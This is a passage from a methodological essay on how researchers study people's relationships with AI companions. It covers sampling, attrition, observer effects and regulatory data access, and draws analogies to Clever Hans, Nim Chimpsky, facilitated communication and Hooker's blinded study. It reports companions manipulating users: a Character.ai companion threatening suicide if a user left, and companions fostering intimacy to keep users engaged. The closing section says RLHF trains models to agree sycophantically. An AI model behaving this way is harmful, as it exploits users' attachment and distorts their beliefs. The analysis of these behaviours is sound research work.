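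Chen and Hiniker call these excerpts objective data because they capture the chatbots' exact words. The wording is objective, but participants picked a few exchanges out of months of chat, in answer to prompts about key moments. One woman reported that her Character.ai companion threatened to kill itself if she left. If accurate, her report shows that a commercial companion can do this, but not how often companions do it. Chen and Hiniker also write that a drive to manufacture intimacy was the dominant characteristic of the companions' behaviour. To check that, a reader would also need the ordinary conversations that people don't usually screenshot, such as those about homework.

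It's hard to say which way the selection biases the results. Someone who is still attached may leave out whatever makes the companion look bad, while someone who left in anger may choose the worst of it. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so the sample could contain both biases.

### Who volunteers

The easiest place for researchers to find participants is a forum for companion users. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users recruited in November 2025 from eight Reddit forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ILoveMyReplika. For *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) recruited 17 users from Reddit forums between December 2025 and February 2026, and accepted only people who reported ongoing close interaction with a companion. People who join such forums and volunteer for a study are probably more committed than people who lost interest after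 two weeks. Eom and Renner acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards English speakers who are comfortable with technology and open about their companions, and that more private users may be missing.

Three of the forums that Chen and colleagues name are also among Eom and Renner's eight. If the two studies agree, the forums may explain some of that agreement, because members read each other's stories and can pick up the same ways of describing a companion. Both teams stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new themes. This rule is common in interview research, but it only shows that the researchers had heard most of what volunteers from these forums had to say. People who had never visited the forums might have raised new themes.

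Forum moderators also influence what researchers can ask. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three moderators from companion communities review their survey. The questions about how humanlike people found their companions raised concerns that they implied AI is conscious, so the team dropped them from the version for two of the forums. Consulting the moderators was considerate and probably necessary, but the researchers lost data on how members of those two forums see their companions.

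The survey drew 502 responses, of which 80 passed a spam check and 43 also passed a quality check. The team had to decide what a genuine relationship looks like. They were suspicious when someone gave the companion's name as "ChatGPT", and looked harder at anyone who claimed a relationship of several years, since general-purpose chatbots are fairly new. These rules are sensible for catching people who only want the gift certificate, but they could also exclude a real user whose relationship doesn't fit the researchers' idea of one.

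### Who stays

To learn how a relationship affects someone, researchers need to follow that person over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.ai and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37%) returned.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't contact most of the others. They had recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active there. About 478 people remained, and the 439 were roughly 92% of them. A study can evidently lose most of its participants for reasons that have little to do with chatbots.

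The losses still weren't random. People with a long record of work on Prolific were more likely to return, while heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. Other things being equal, the odds of returning were about 37% lower for someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average. Heavy users matter most to research on long relationships, and people who were doing well might have had good things to say about their companions.

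Zhang and colleagues used each person's first survey to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusted the results statistically. As they acknowledge, this correction can't fully account for reasons nobody measured, such as a new boyfriend or a breakdown. People who engaged more at the start tended to engage more a year later, and those who engaged more a year later had lower well-being. Through this route, one standard deviation more engagement at the start went with well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Because this effect is so small, even a modest unmeasured difference between those who came back and those who didn't could change the conclusion.

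Shorter studies lose people too. Hwang and colleagues paid participants $6.50 for each weekly chat with their research bot, and the number taking part still fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth.

### The effect of being watched

Researchers could avoid relying on chosen excerpts by watching conversations as they happen. But many users value these conversations partly because nobody is watching. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees, who is autistic and says people judge them for oversharing, feels safer telling certain things to an AI. Another might filter what they say to a therapist but doesn't do so with an AI. If a researcher reads along, users lose some of this advantage, and the researcher sees a different kind of conversation from the one they wanted to study.

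The nearest evidence comes from people who share a chatbot subscription. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 such people in Korea and interviewed 36. Anyone on a shared account can usually open the others' chats, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking. Many expected others to look at theirs, so they wrote more politely, avoided sensitive subjects, deleted chats or kept a separate free account for private questions. One participant thought about asking for a fortune reading based on their birth date but decided not to.

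Some people wrote for the audience instead. One reworded requests for English practice so that their English would look a bit better to anyone reading. Another asked the chatbot, after a fight with his girlfriend, whether she wasn't the one at fault. She saw the message and asked why he had phrased it that way. A log from a watched account may therefore omit some things and include others that the user wrote for the watcher.

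The observers in this study were relatives, colleagues and other co-users, who can embarrass someone in daily life. A researcher who promises confidentiality might inhibit people less, and participants might forget about the researcher after a few weeks. Song and colleagues also relied on self-reports and did not compare participants' messages on shared and private accounts. So the study makes it likely that observation changes what people tell an AI, but it doesn't show how much a research project would change it.

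A study can also affect the relationship itself. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had ended her relationship with an AI companion several years earlier. When she logged back in to look at her old chats for the study, the companion told her it had missed her and asked how she was.

Researchers can instead ask for old conversations, which users wrote without a researcher in mind. But users must still agree to hand them over, and fully explaining why the researchers want them may affect who agrees or what they do next. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. The invitation did not mention that they had been selected because of that donation, and the consent form referred only to connecting their answers to "prior research records". This probably made participants less self-conscious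 about their old chats, but they also had less reason to realise that the new study would use those chats.

### What the provider controls

The company that runs an AI companion can study its users without recruiting them, because it already has their conversations. Chen and Hiniker point out that it also makes money when users invest in the relationship. If they are right that companions coax users into staying, the company is best placed to measure this but among those with the least to gain from publishing the results. Providers have published some analyses of their users' conversations, using AI systems to code them, but outside researchers generally can't check the results against the conversations.

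Providers also influence which products outsiders study, because they decide whether users can export their data. Hwang and colleagues limited their research to Replika and Character.ai, partly because these were the only companion platforms that allowed it at the time.

A provider can also change the companion halfway through a study. Zhang and colleagues collected their two surveys between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to Character.ai's records of model updates or moderation changes. If a user reports in the second survey that she confides in the companion less than before, she may have grown tired of it, or the company may have made it colder. Researchers who have only her two survey answers can't tell which happened.

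Researchers can study the effects of a change by comparing what people wrote before and after a publicly known date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people with companions on ChatGPT were upset. Lee, Bo and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and compared their mood and topics before and after the release. The forum members hadn't chosen the date, so it is easier to connect a sudden change in the forum with GPT-5 than with something in one member's life. The researchers found that changes by the platforms disrupted participants' relationships more than friends, online communities or public opinion did.

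A company may not announce smaller changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used exported histories that recorded which model wrote each reply, so researchers can see when a user moved from one model to another. But a company can also alter a companion's manner by changing the model's hidden instructions, and the model's name may not reveal that change.

### The complaint against outside researchers

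People in relationships with AI complain about the outsiders who study them. *Who Gets Hurt*, an online essay by a writer with an AI creative partner, argues that researchers treat attachment to AI as a pathology and all users as one population. It says they don't measure "relational posture", the attitude a person brings to the AI and keeps up over time, including what they reward, question, ignore and allow. The essay distinguishes people who use an AI as an emotional appliance, or reward it for telling them the story they prefer, from people who are open to it but also argue with it and learn how it works. According to the essay, these more thoughtful users benefit most, suffer most when a company retires a model, and are then described as deluded.

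*More Than a Mirror*, by someone who has spent two years in a relationship with Claude, objects to commentators who theorise from a distance. It criticises an essay by Anna Mikeda, an AI psychology engineer, which claims that current AI partners cannot want anything of their own or surprise anyone. *More Than a Mirror* argues that Mikeda would have found many counterexamples if she had talked to people in long relationships with AI.

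The essay's point about posture is a fair methodological objection. If half of a study's participants gain a point of well-being and the other half lose one, the average effect is zero, so a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that companions make no difference. But the essay goes too far when it says that every study treats users as one population. Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided. Lee, Bo and colleagues grouped their respondents by the strategies they used to steer a companion's behaviour and by how open they were to steering it. Still, none of these measures captures whether a user questions what the AI tells her, which is the essay's main idea.

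The essay also criticizes a review of research on romantic AI companions for counting the distress that follows sudden software updates among the pitfalls of these relationships, when companies cause it. Researchers should separate harms caused by companies from harms caused by the relationships themselves, since a company could fix its updates without anyone giving up a companion. Still, the updates cause distress because people are attached to their companions, and someone deciding whether to get attached would want to know about that risk.

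The charge of prejudice also has some merit. Lee, Bo and colleagues write that researchers mostly view AI companionship negatively. *Who Gets Hurt* discusses a study that measured how far people attributed experience, agency and consciousness to an AI and called this anthropomorphism. It objects that a high score may simply reflect openness to a possibility that philosophers still debate. A researcher breaks Christensen's Independence principle by discounting what a user says about a companion because the user thinks it may have a mind, when that is the question in dispute. Eom and Renner instead suspended judgment about the value of these relationships while they explored what people get from them. This makes it easier to hear what users have to say, but it leaves open whether the relationships are good for them.

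However, caution about causes isn't prejudice. *Who Gets Hurt* describes a survey in which companion users scored higher on life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose, and interprets the researchers' call for work on causes as reluctance to accept good news. But the companions may not have made these users happier, since happier people may be more inclined to try one. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' result. They measured later engagement and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to chatbots, rather than chatbots making them unhappy. An observer who demands proof of cause from only one of these studies is biased.

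Other parts of the complaint could make it impossible to test. If coming to harm is itself proof that someone had the wrong posture, no amount of harm would count against the idea that thoughtful engagement is good for people. To avoid this, a researcher would have to rate posture before knowing the outcome, using signs a stranger could find in a log, such as how often the user challenges a reply. Users' own descriptions wouldn't be enough, because hardly anyone would say they treat a companion like an appliance.

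A reader who commented on *More Than a Mirror* thinks it is nearly impossible to appreciate these relationships without having been in one, and suggests that the field needs researchers with AI companions. Such researchers would probably ask better questions. But if nobody else's judgment counts, the field has excluded its sceptics. Believers could then say that a researcher who tried a companion for six months and felt nothing never really had a relationship. *More Than a Mirror* makes the more modest request that researchers talk to people in these relationships.

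The essay also makes some claims that an outsider could partly check. Its writer says that Claude ended four heated conversations that the writer wanted to continue, and that it repeatedly stated a preference for an exclusive relationship, across different conversations and model versions, without being prompted to. An outsider could read the logs to see what came before each of these moments, and run fresh sessions to see whether the preference also appears without the writer's stored notes and habits of conversation. Neither check could show that Claude wants anything, and no test will help if someone treats every ordinary explanation as an outsider's dismissal.

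### Researchers who use the same systems

Researchers with no connection to these systems are also hard to find, since many use them at work. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify what participants wrote about their relationships with chatbots and GPT-5.1 name the resulting groups. Lee, Bo and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label the topics on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Most companions there ran on ChatGPT, and many members were angry about GPT-5, so a model from the GPT-5 family helped describe a community's reaction to GPT-5. People checked samples of the classifications in the first study and of the topic labels in the second.

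Personal experience can also make a researcher less of an outsider. Eom and Renner state that they were personally familiar with some of what their participants described, including loneliness and unmet relational needs. They tried to notice when their assumptions were getting in the way and treated their categories as provisional. Such familiarity may help a researcher understand an interviewee, but it may also make the comfort an AI companion provides seem more convincing than it should.

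A researcher who has ChatGPT tidy up code every morning might share one of the user's habits, such as trusting a reply because it is fluent, though this doesn't make the researcher an embedded observer of a stranger's relationship. A researcher who refuses to use any AI, and so has never seen a chatbot's memory feature, may be as impressed as the user by an ordinary reference to an old conversation. Readers can better judge researchers' distance if they disclose which systems they use, how often, and whether they are attached to any of them. How much this matters depends on the claim. Daily use of ChatGPT is hardly a problem for counting how often a companion mentions a birthday, but it could influence a judgment about whether the companion is caring.

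### Access in late 2026

Outside researchers can try to get data that the provider doesn't volunteer, either through the law or from users. The main legal route in Europe is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already publicly accessible, or go through vetting to request data that isn't. Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, so the law requires a form of independence of stake.

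According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data only from very large platforms and search engines, and only to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include threats to public health, so a study of companions and mental health might qualify, but a study of whether one companion understands one user almost certainly wouldn't.

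The procedure is also new. The rules on vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). More than six months later, regulators met the companies to help start the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

For most of that time, it was unclear whether Article 40 applied to chatbots. The legal question was whether a service that writes an answer instead of returning links is a search engine, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU and the compliance deadline as January 2027. The decision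 also covers Reddit, where many of these studies recruit their participants.

The law now covers ChatGPT, a major chatbot that some people use as a companion, though OpenAI does not yet have to comply. It does not appear to cover the dedicated companion apps. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision, so Replika and Character.ai were not already supervised this way. A chatbot inside a large social network may come under the DSA through the network, and a Commission source in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* contrasted ChatGPT with Grok on these grounds. It is not yet clear whether researchers can use a search engine's designation to study private conversations with a companion. Vermeulen and Lemoine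 (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, the FTC asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. It can demand this kind of information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. But the inquiry gives outside researchers no right to see the data. They can use only what the FTC publishes, and the law restricts its publication of trade secrets and confidential business information.

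Data donation requires nothing from the company except an export. Under the EU's data protection law, people can request a copy of their data from a company and give it to researchers. The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* did this with their ChatGPT histories. Researchers can also combine a donated log with a separate survey or interview, which would record whether users felt understood, information that RealCompanion lacks.

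Donation raises difficult choices about privacy. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories. This protected donors' identities but made it impossible to delete a history if its donor later changed their mind. Dona, another tool that Zhao, Magu and colleagues describe, removes the text of messages before they leave the user's browser and passes on only information such as their times and lengths. Researchers can use this information to study who writes more, but not to tell whether a message was kind or cruel.

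Many people also never complete a donation. Zhao, Magu and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. In the research behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 767 of 2,884 participants, also about 27%, completed the first study and donated a ChatGPT history. The researchers recontacted those 767 and received histories from 425, or about 15% of the original group.

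In the Facebook study, people who trusted researchers were more willing to donate their data and more likely to succeed in doing so. If companion users who feel insulted by researchers keep their logs to themselves, the data that could test complaints like *Who Gets Hurt* will leave out the people who make them.

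## What have outside observers added in earlier disputes?

Psychologists have settled several earlier disputes in which the people closest to the evidence were sincere and experienced but possibly wrong. A retired schoolteacher in Berlin believed that his horse could do arithmetic. In the early 1990s, carers believed that they were helping people who couldn't speak to type their own thoughts. Outsiders who only watched often left just as convinced. It helped more to hide the correct answer from the person who might be supplying it, or to hide the source of the evidence from the person judging it.

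### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten showed his horse, Hans, every day in a courtyard and never charged for it. Hans answered questions in German by tapping a hoof or moving his head. He appeared to add, read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes, and he could do much of this for other people when von Osten was away.

In September 1904 a group of thirteen men examined the horse Hans for tricks. One of them managed a circus and knew how trainers signal to animals. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist in the group, described its members as reputable men with no reason to risk their reputations. They found no tricks, and they also ruled out the familiar kinds of unintentional signal. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the group hadn't said so. But in all the tests up to then, somebody present had known the answer.

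Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. *Clever Hans* describes how he tested reading by showing the horse number cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst compared the results with tests in which the questioner knew the answer.

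| Task | Right when the questioner didn't know the answer | Right when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he got 2 of 35 problems right when the questioner was certainly out of sight, and 50 of 56 when he could see them. Pfungst eventually found that Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. To confirm this, Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

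The separation had to be thorough to work. In one series, Hans correctly gave the weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was in the courtyard, happened to know those four. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst was unsure in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as unseen. On Pfungst's figures, that would have made Hans right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, compared with 24% in the tests where he clearly had not seen him.

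Von Osten ran his own experiments to test his belief that Hans could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly. He tried blocking the sound, for example with ear-muffs. In 20 tests where his theory predicted failure, Hans got 95% wrong. In 28 tests where it predicted success, Hans got every one right. But von Osten knew which result to expect each time, and his theory was false. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans did just as well if nobody asked the question, even inwardly.

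Sceptics gave the signal too. Pfungst doubted Hans when they first met, yet Hans responded to him immediately, because Pfungst had unknowingly copied the behaviour of von Osten and Schillings, another regular questioner. Later, Pfungst took the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them discovered what he was looking for.

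Schillings had believed in Hans's intelligence, and critics had attacked him along with von Osten. But he helped run the first tests in which nobody knew the answer, and they changed his mind. Von Osten flew into a rage at Hans when the horse failed the blinder tests. The next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever, and he later forbade further experiments.

A user may cue her AI companion as unwittingly as von Osten cued Hans, but her cues are in the text that the model receives, so a researcher who has all of that text doesn't need to catch a tiny movement of the head. A more important difference is that Hans could do nothing people had claimed for him without his cues, whereas an LLM can do arithmetic and write a warm, apt reply to a complete stranger. Taking away the user's contributions would therefore show only how much of a particular reply had depended on her, and would not expose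 the companion as taking away von Osten's cues exposed Hans.

### Nim and his teachers

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs from American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, started a similar project with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Terrace at first hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter.

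Nim, a chimpanzee, learned 125 signs. His teachers whispered what he signed into a small tape recorder, noting whether each sign was spontaneous or prompted. Over about a year and a half, they logged more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs. The two-sign combinations looked as if they followed rules; for example, Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) argued in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that the combinations were too varied to have been learned by rote, and that simple habits of putting certain signs first or last didn't explain them either.

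The researchers transcribed three and a half hours of videotape from nine sessions, including the teachers' signs. They compared Nim with children at a similar stage of language learning.

| Measure | Nim | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on utterances that only repeated some or all of the adult's words or signs | 39% | 18% |
| Utterances that added something new to the adult's | 7% | 21% |

Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in about seven in ten of the utterances they checked for overlap, mostly because he had started while she was still signing. Researchers who had filmed children reported almost no interruptions. As children learn to talk, their sentences get longer and carry more information. Nim's combinations averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs over the last 19 months of the project, and his longest, a 16-sign request for an orange, was mostly repetition.

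Neither the teachers nor the many visiting experts fluent in sign language had realised how much Nim depended on his teachers' prompts. The teachers' notes couldn't have revealed it, because the teacher who decided whether a sign was spontaneous might also have prompted it. Terrace had watched the tapes before without noticing that the teachers made the same signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did. In Scientific American's *Project Nim*, he explains that he always watched Nim's hands because he thought they were making history.

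The people who discovered this were insiders. Terrace was the only member of the project who kept a close bond with Nim throughout. Laura-Ann Petitto, another author, had supervised Nim's care. Teachers transcribed their own sessions, and the two people who checked short segments of the transcripts were also teachers, who agreed with each other 82% of the time. So the team was involved in the work it was judging and had a stake in the result, though the result disappointed them. They got their outside view from recordings that showed the teacher as well as Nim, and from a comparison group that gave them a baseline for ordinary conversation.

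Terrace and colleagues then looked at two films about other signing apes. One showed 35 of Washoe's combinations, and each followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. They also had a simpler explanation for her signs about the swan. Someone had asked Washoe what she saw, and she may have named the water and then the bird. A single example can't show that she meant a bird that lives on water. A researcher would also need to know whether she regularly put describing signs before the signs for what they described.

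Other ape-language researchers, including the Gardners, replied that Nim was a poor test case because of how he was brought up and taught. The project's record partly supports this reply. Nim had 60 temporary volunteer teachers in under four years, and changes of staff upset him more as he got older. Terrace and colleagues recommended that any future project use a small, stable group of teachers. Some students who had looked after Nim also disagreed with the way Terrace ran the experiment. A better upbringing might have produced a better signer, so the study couldn't prove that no ape can learn to make a sentence.

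The reply works less well as a defence of the earlier evidence. If Washoe's best-known combinations followed her teachers' prompts, her happier childhood doesn't make them stronger evidence. But edited films are weak evidence too. Terrace and colleagues reasonably assumed that film-makers would have chosen the apes' best signing, but a teacher showing off a chimpanzee for the camera may also prompt more than usual.

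Summerfield and colleagues compare this episode with research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They blame the ape researchers' reliance on anecdotes, their attachment to the animals and their failure to state what a more ordinary explanation would predict. They also connect Nim with Hans, but they say Hans's cue was the trainer's breath. Pfungst had tested breathing and found that it made no difference.

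Much of this criticism applies to companion users who collect remarkable replies. But Summerfield and colleagues also point out that, unlike Nim, an AI system did master natural language. Nim failed because he mostly repeated his teachers and added little, whereas a chatbot adds a great deal, in grammatical sentences its user has never written, and would easily pass the tests he failed. Original wording is therefore much weaker evidence for a chatbot than it would have been for Nim, because a companion can say something new about its user's grief without having noticed anything particular about her.

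### Who was typing?

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types. Some people who had never spoken appeared to write fluent messages this way. The facilitators felt that they were only steadying a hand.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested facilitated communication in 1993 at the O.D. Heck Center in New York State. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, describes how the team used a T-shaped screen to show one picture to the facilitator and another to the person typing. In some trials both saw the same picture, in some they saw different ones, and in others the facilitator saw nothing. The pairs named the picture correctly only when both had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, the only correct names typed were for the picture the facilitator had seen.

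This last result is more informative than a simple failure would have been. Someone might type nothing sensible because they are tired, anxious or confused by the screen, but that wouldn't explain why they typed the name of a picture they never saw.

The apparatus itself could still have disturbed people. Another team did without it, according to an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club. While the facilitator was out of the room, they showed each of 23 people a picture of a familiar object and named it aloud. The facilitator then came back and helped the person type what they had seen. Each person worked in their usual setting with a facilitator of their choice, and had three trials on each of two days. Nobody labeled or described the object accurately.

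*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website critical of the method, quotes the Heck Center team as having fully expected to find some evidence that the messages were genuine. Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators seem truly unaware that they are writing the messages, and are surprised when shown the evidence. Facilitators held the hand that typed, but their feeling that they weren't writing the messages was no guide to whether they were.

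Both experiments showed that these messages didn't come from the disabled people, but not that the disabled people had nothing to say. Similarly, if a researcher found that a user had supplied everything her AI companion seemed to know about her, that would settle where the knowledge came from but not other questions about the companion.

Facilitated communication resembles an AI relationship in that one party can contribute to the other's words without noticing. Borges unknowingly contributed to Liv's reply when he asked about its feelings, but he didn't write it. A chatbot produces text without anyone physically guiding it, so authorship is divided between the user, the developer and the model, and the useful question is which parts came from whom. Observers testing the claim "it understands me" also lack the agreed correct answer that the picture tests had.

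### Couples and the people around them

Predictions of how long a relationship will last can be checked later. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students who were dating, their roommates and their parents to predict how long the relationship would last and to rate its quality. According to Newswise's press release on the research, there were 74 students across two studies, with follow-ups after six months and a year.

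The students were the most optimistic and confident, but they tended to be less accurate than both their roommates and their parents. They focused on the strengths of the relationship. In the press release, MacDonald and Ross say that a second opinion helps here, especially a roommate's.

But the students' ratings of relationship quality predicted whether they would still be together after a year better than their roommates' or parents' ratings did. The students knew more about the relationship than anyone else but made poor use of that knowledge when predicting how long it would last. A student might have rated her satisfaction as middling, for example, and still predicted that the relationship would last for years. If MacDonald and Ross had asked only for forecasts, and not separately about quality, the students would have seemed to be poor judges of their relationships in general.

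This case fits the others less neatly because nobody kept anything from the roommates. They presumably learned much of what they knew from the students themselves, and they still made better forecasts. So some distance can help without a special arrangement, at least when outsiders are less inclined to hope for a particular answer. Still, *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting*, a review by Gordon, Thorson and colleagues, says that it remains hard to predict a specific couple's future with useful accuracy. Confidence is not much of a guide to who is right either, since Swann and Gill cite research in which people's confidence in predicting what others would do was only modestly related to their accuracy.

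In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed a more general account of what people know better about themselves and what others know better about them, called the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. In this model, who judges a trait better depends on how easily other people can observe it and how much it matters to the person's self-image. People should be the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside and neither very flattering nor very shameful, such as how anxious they tend to be. Friends should be better judges of traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence or creativity, because the wish distorts self-judgment. For traits that are easy to see and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness, it should make little difference who is asked.

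Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and by strangers, and checked all three against the people's test results and behavior in the laboratory. The results broadly followed the model. Self-ratings were most accurate for anxiety and related traits, and friends' ratings were most accurate for intelligence and creativity. Strangers' ratings of talkativeness were about as accurate as anyone's.

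On this model, a companion user should be the better judge of how lonely she feels in the evening. A friend may be the better judge of whether the relationship has made her kinder, or whether she is as critical of the AI's advice as she thinks. The friend has an advantage only in judging what a friend can observe. If the user talks to her companion alone in her bedroom and behaves the same at dinner, her friend has little evidence to judge by.

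Vazire's model concerns what people know about a person, so it doesn't cover who would judge the AI better. The dating research has a similar limit. A roommate can meet the boyfriend, notice that he looks bored and ask him what he thinks. The relationship may also end because he wants to leave. A relationship with an AI companion may end because the company retires a model or raises the price, and someone who predicts that correctly has learned something about the company. A long relationship with an AI is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than a long relationship with a person who was free to leave.

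### Hooker's blinded judges

In the 1950s, most psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States regarded homosexuality as a symptom of severe emotional disorder. They were outsiders, and their distance from gay men was part of the problem. Few of them had ever examined gay men who weren't patients, prisoners or soldiers in military detention. They also had theories about homosexuality, and Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, thought it unrealistic to expect clinicians to put these aside if they knew that a test came from a gay man.

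Hooker therefore used blinding, which means withholding information from participants or judges that could bias their responses. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957), she recruited 30 gay men with help from the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, intelligence and education. No one in either group was in therapy. All 60 took the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Many clinicians then considered it the best measure of personality as a whole, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality.

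Hooker removed all identifying details except age and put the records in random order. Two Rorschach experts rated how well adjusted each man was, from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted). They rated about two-thirds of both the gay and the heterosexual men as average or better, and neither expert's ratings differed significantly between the two groups.

Next, Hooker gave the experts the records in their matched pairs and asked them to pick out the gay man in each. Guessing would get about 15 of the 30 pairs right, and the experts got 17 and 18. They complained that there were no clues, or that they just had to guess. One remarked that the gay men seemed to "have all the good things", meaning favourable signs in their inkblot responses.

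The experts made the same choice in 19 pairs and were both wrong in 7 of them. When they agreed, they were right 63% of the time, hardly better than the 57% and 60% they managed separately. A patient who got the same diagnosis from both might reasonably have been more confident in it than that accuracy justified.

In Hooker's study, blinding guarded against the prejudice of outsiders. If the men had said they were leading ordinary lives, a clinician who believed homosexuality was a disorder could have put that down to denial. It was harder to dismiss two experts who used the profession's own test and couldn't tell which men were homosexual. Hooker wasn't detached from the people she studied, and she could find these men only because a gay organisation trusted her enough to bring in its members and their friends. Even so, the American Psychiatric Association kept homosexuality on its list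 of mental disorders until 1973.

The study had weaknesses, and Hooker pointed out several of them. Her volunteers weren't a random sample, and nobody knew how to get one. She also turned away five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed, knowing which group each man belonged to. So the study couldn't establish how common emotional problems were among gay men in general. But the experts found most of the 30 gay men to be doing well, which was evidence against the claim that homosexuality is always a symptom of severe disorder.

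The ratings were also imprecise. The two experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, though they were within one point of each other for 42. Imprecise ratings can hide a real difference between groups, so the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than the large number of gay men who got good ratings. Hooker also scored the inkblot tests herself. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psych Today*, she found a few statistically significant differences, but not enough to tell the groups apart reliably.

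Users of AI companions who complain that researchers treat them as ill could ask for the same kind of test. Clinicians could assess people's well-being without knowing who had a companion. If the clinicians couldn't pick out the companion users, that would be strong evidence against the idea that only disturbed people form these attachments, though it would not show whether the relationships had helped.

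Blinding is harder when the evidence is a record of the relationship itself. Hooker could remove a man's sexual orientation from his inkblot record and leave the rest intact. A researcher can remove the names from a companion's chat log, but anyone who reads a few pages will probably realise that one of the two is an AI and judge the log with their opinion of such relationships in mind.

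## Why can the AI partner not confirm what the user believes?

After eight months, the user might ask her companion whether it has come to understand her. Suppose it says yes and mentions her sister's illness and her habit of joking when she is frightened. If she shows that reply to her brother as proof, she is using the companion as an AI validator, an AI system whose agreement someone offers as evidence that a claim is true. The reply supports her belief only if the companion would have been less likely to give it had the belief been false. But the companion would probably have agreed either way, partly because of its training.

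### How a companion comes to agree

After an LLM has learned to continue text, its developer usually trains it further on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the LLM to score higher with the reward model while keeping it close to a fixed starting point, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes. Truth affects the scores only if the people comparing replies noticed and cared about it. If they tended to choose whichever reply agreed with the user, the LLM learns to agree.

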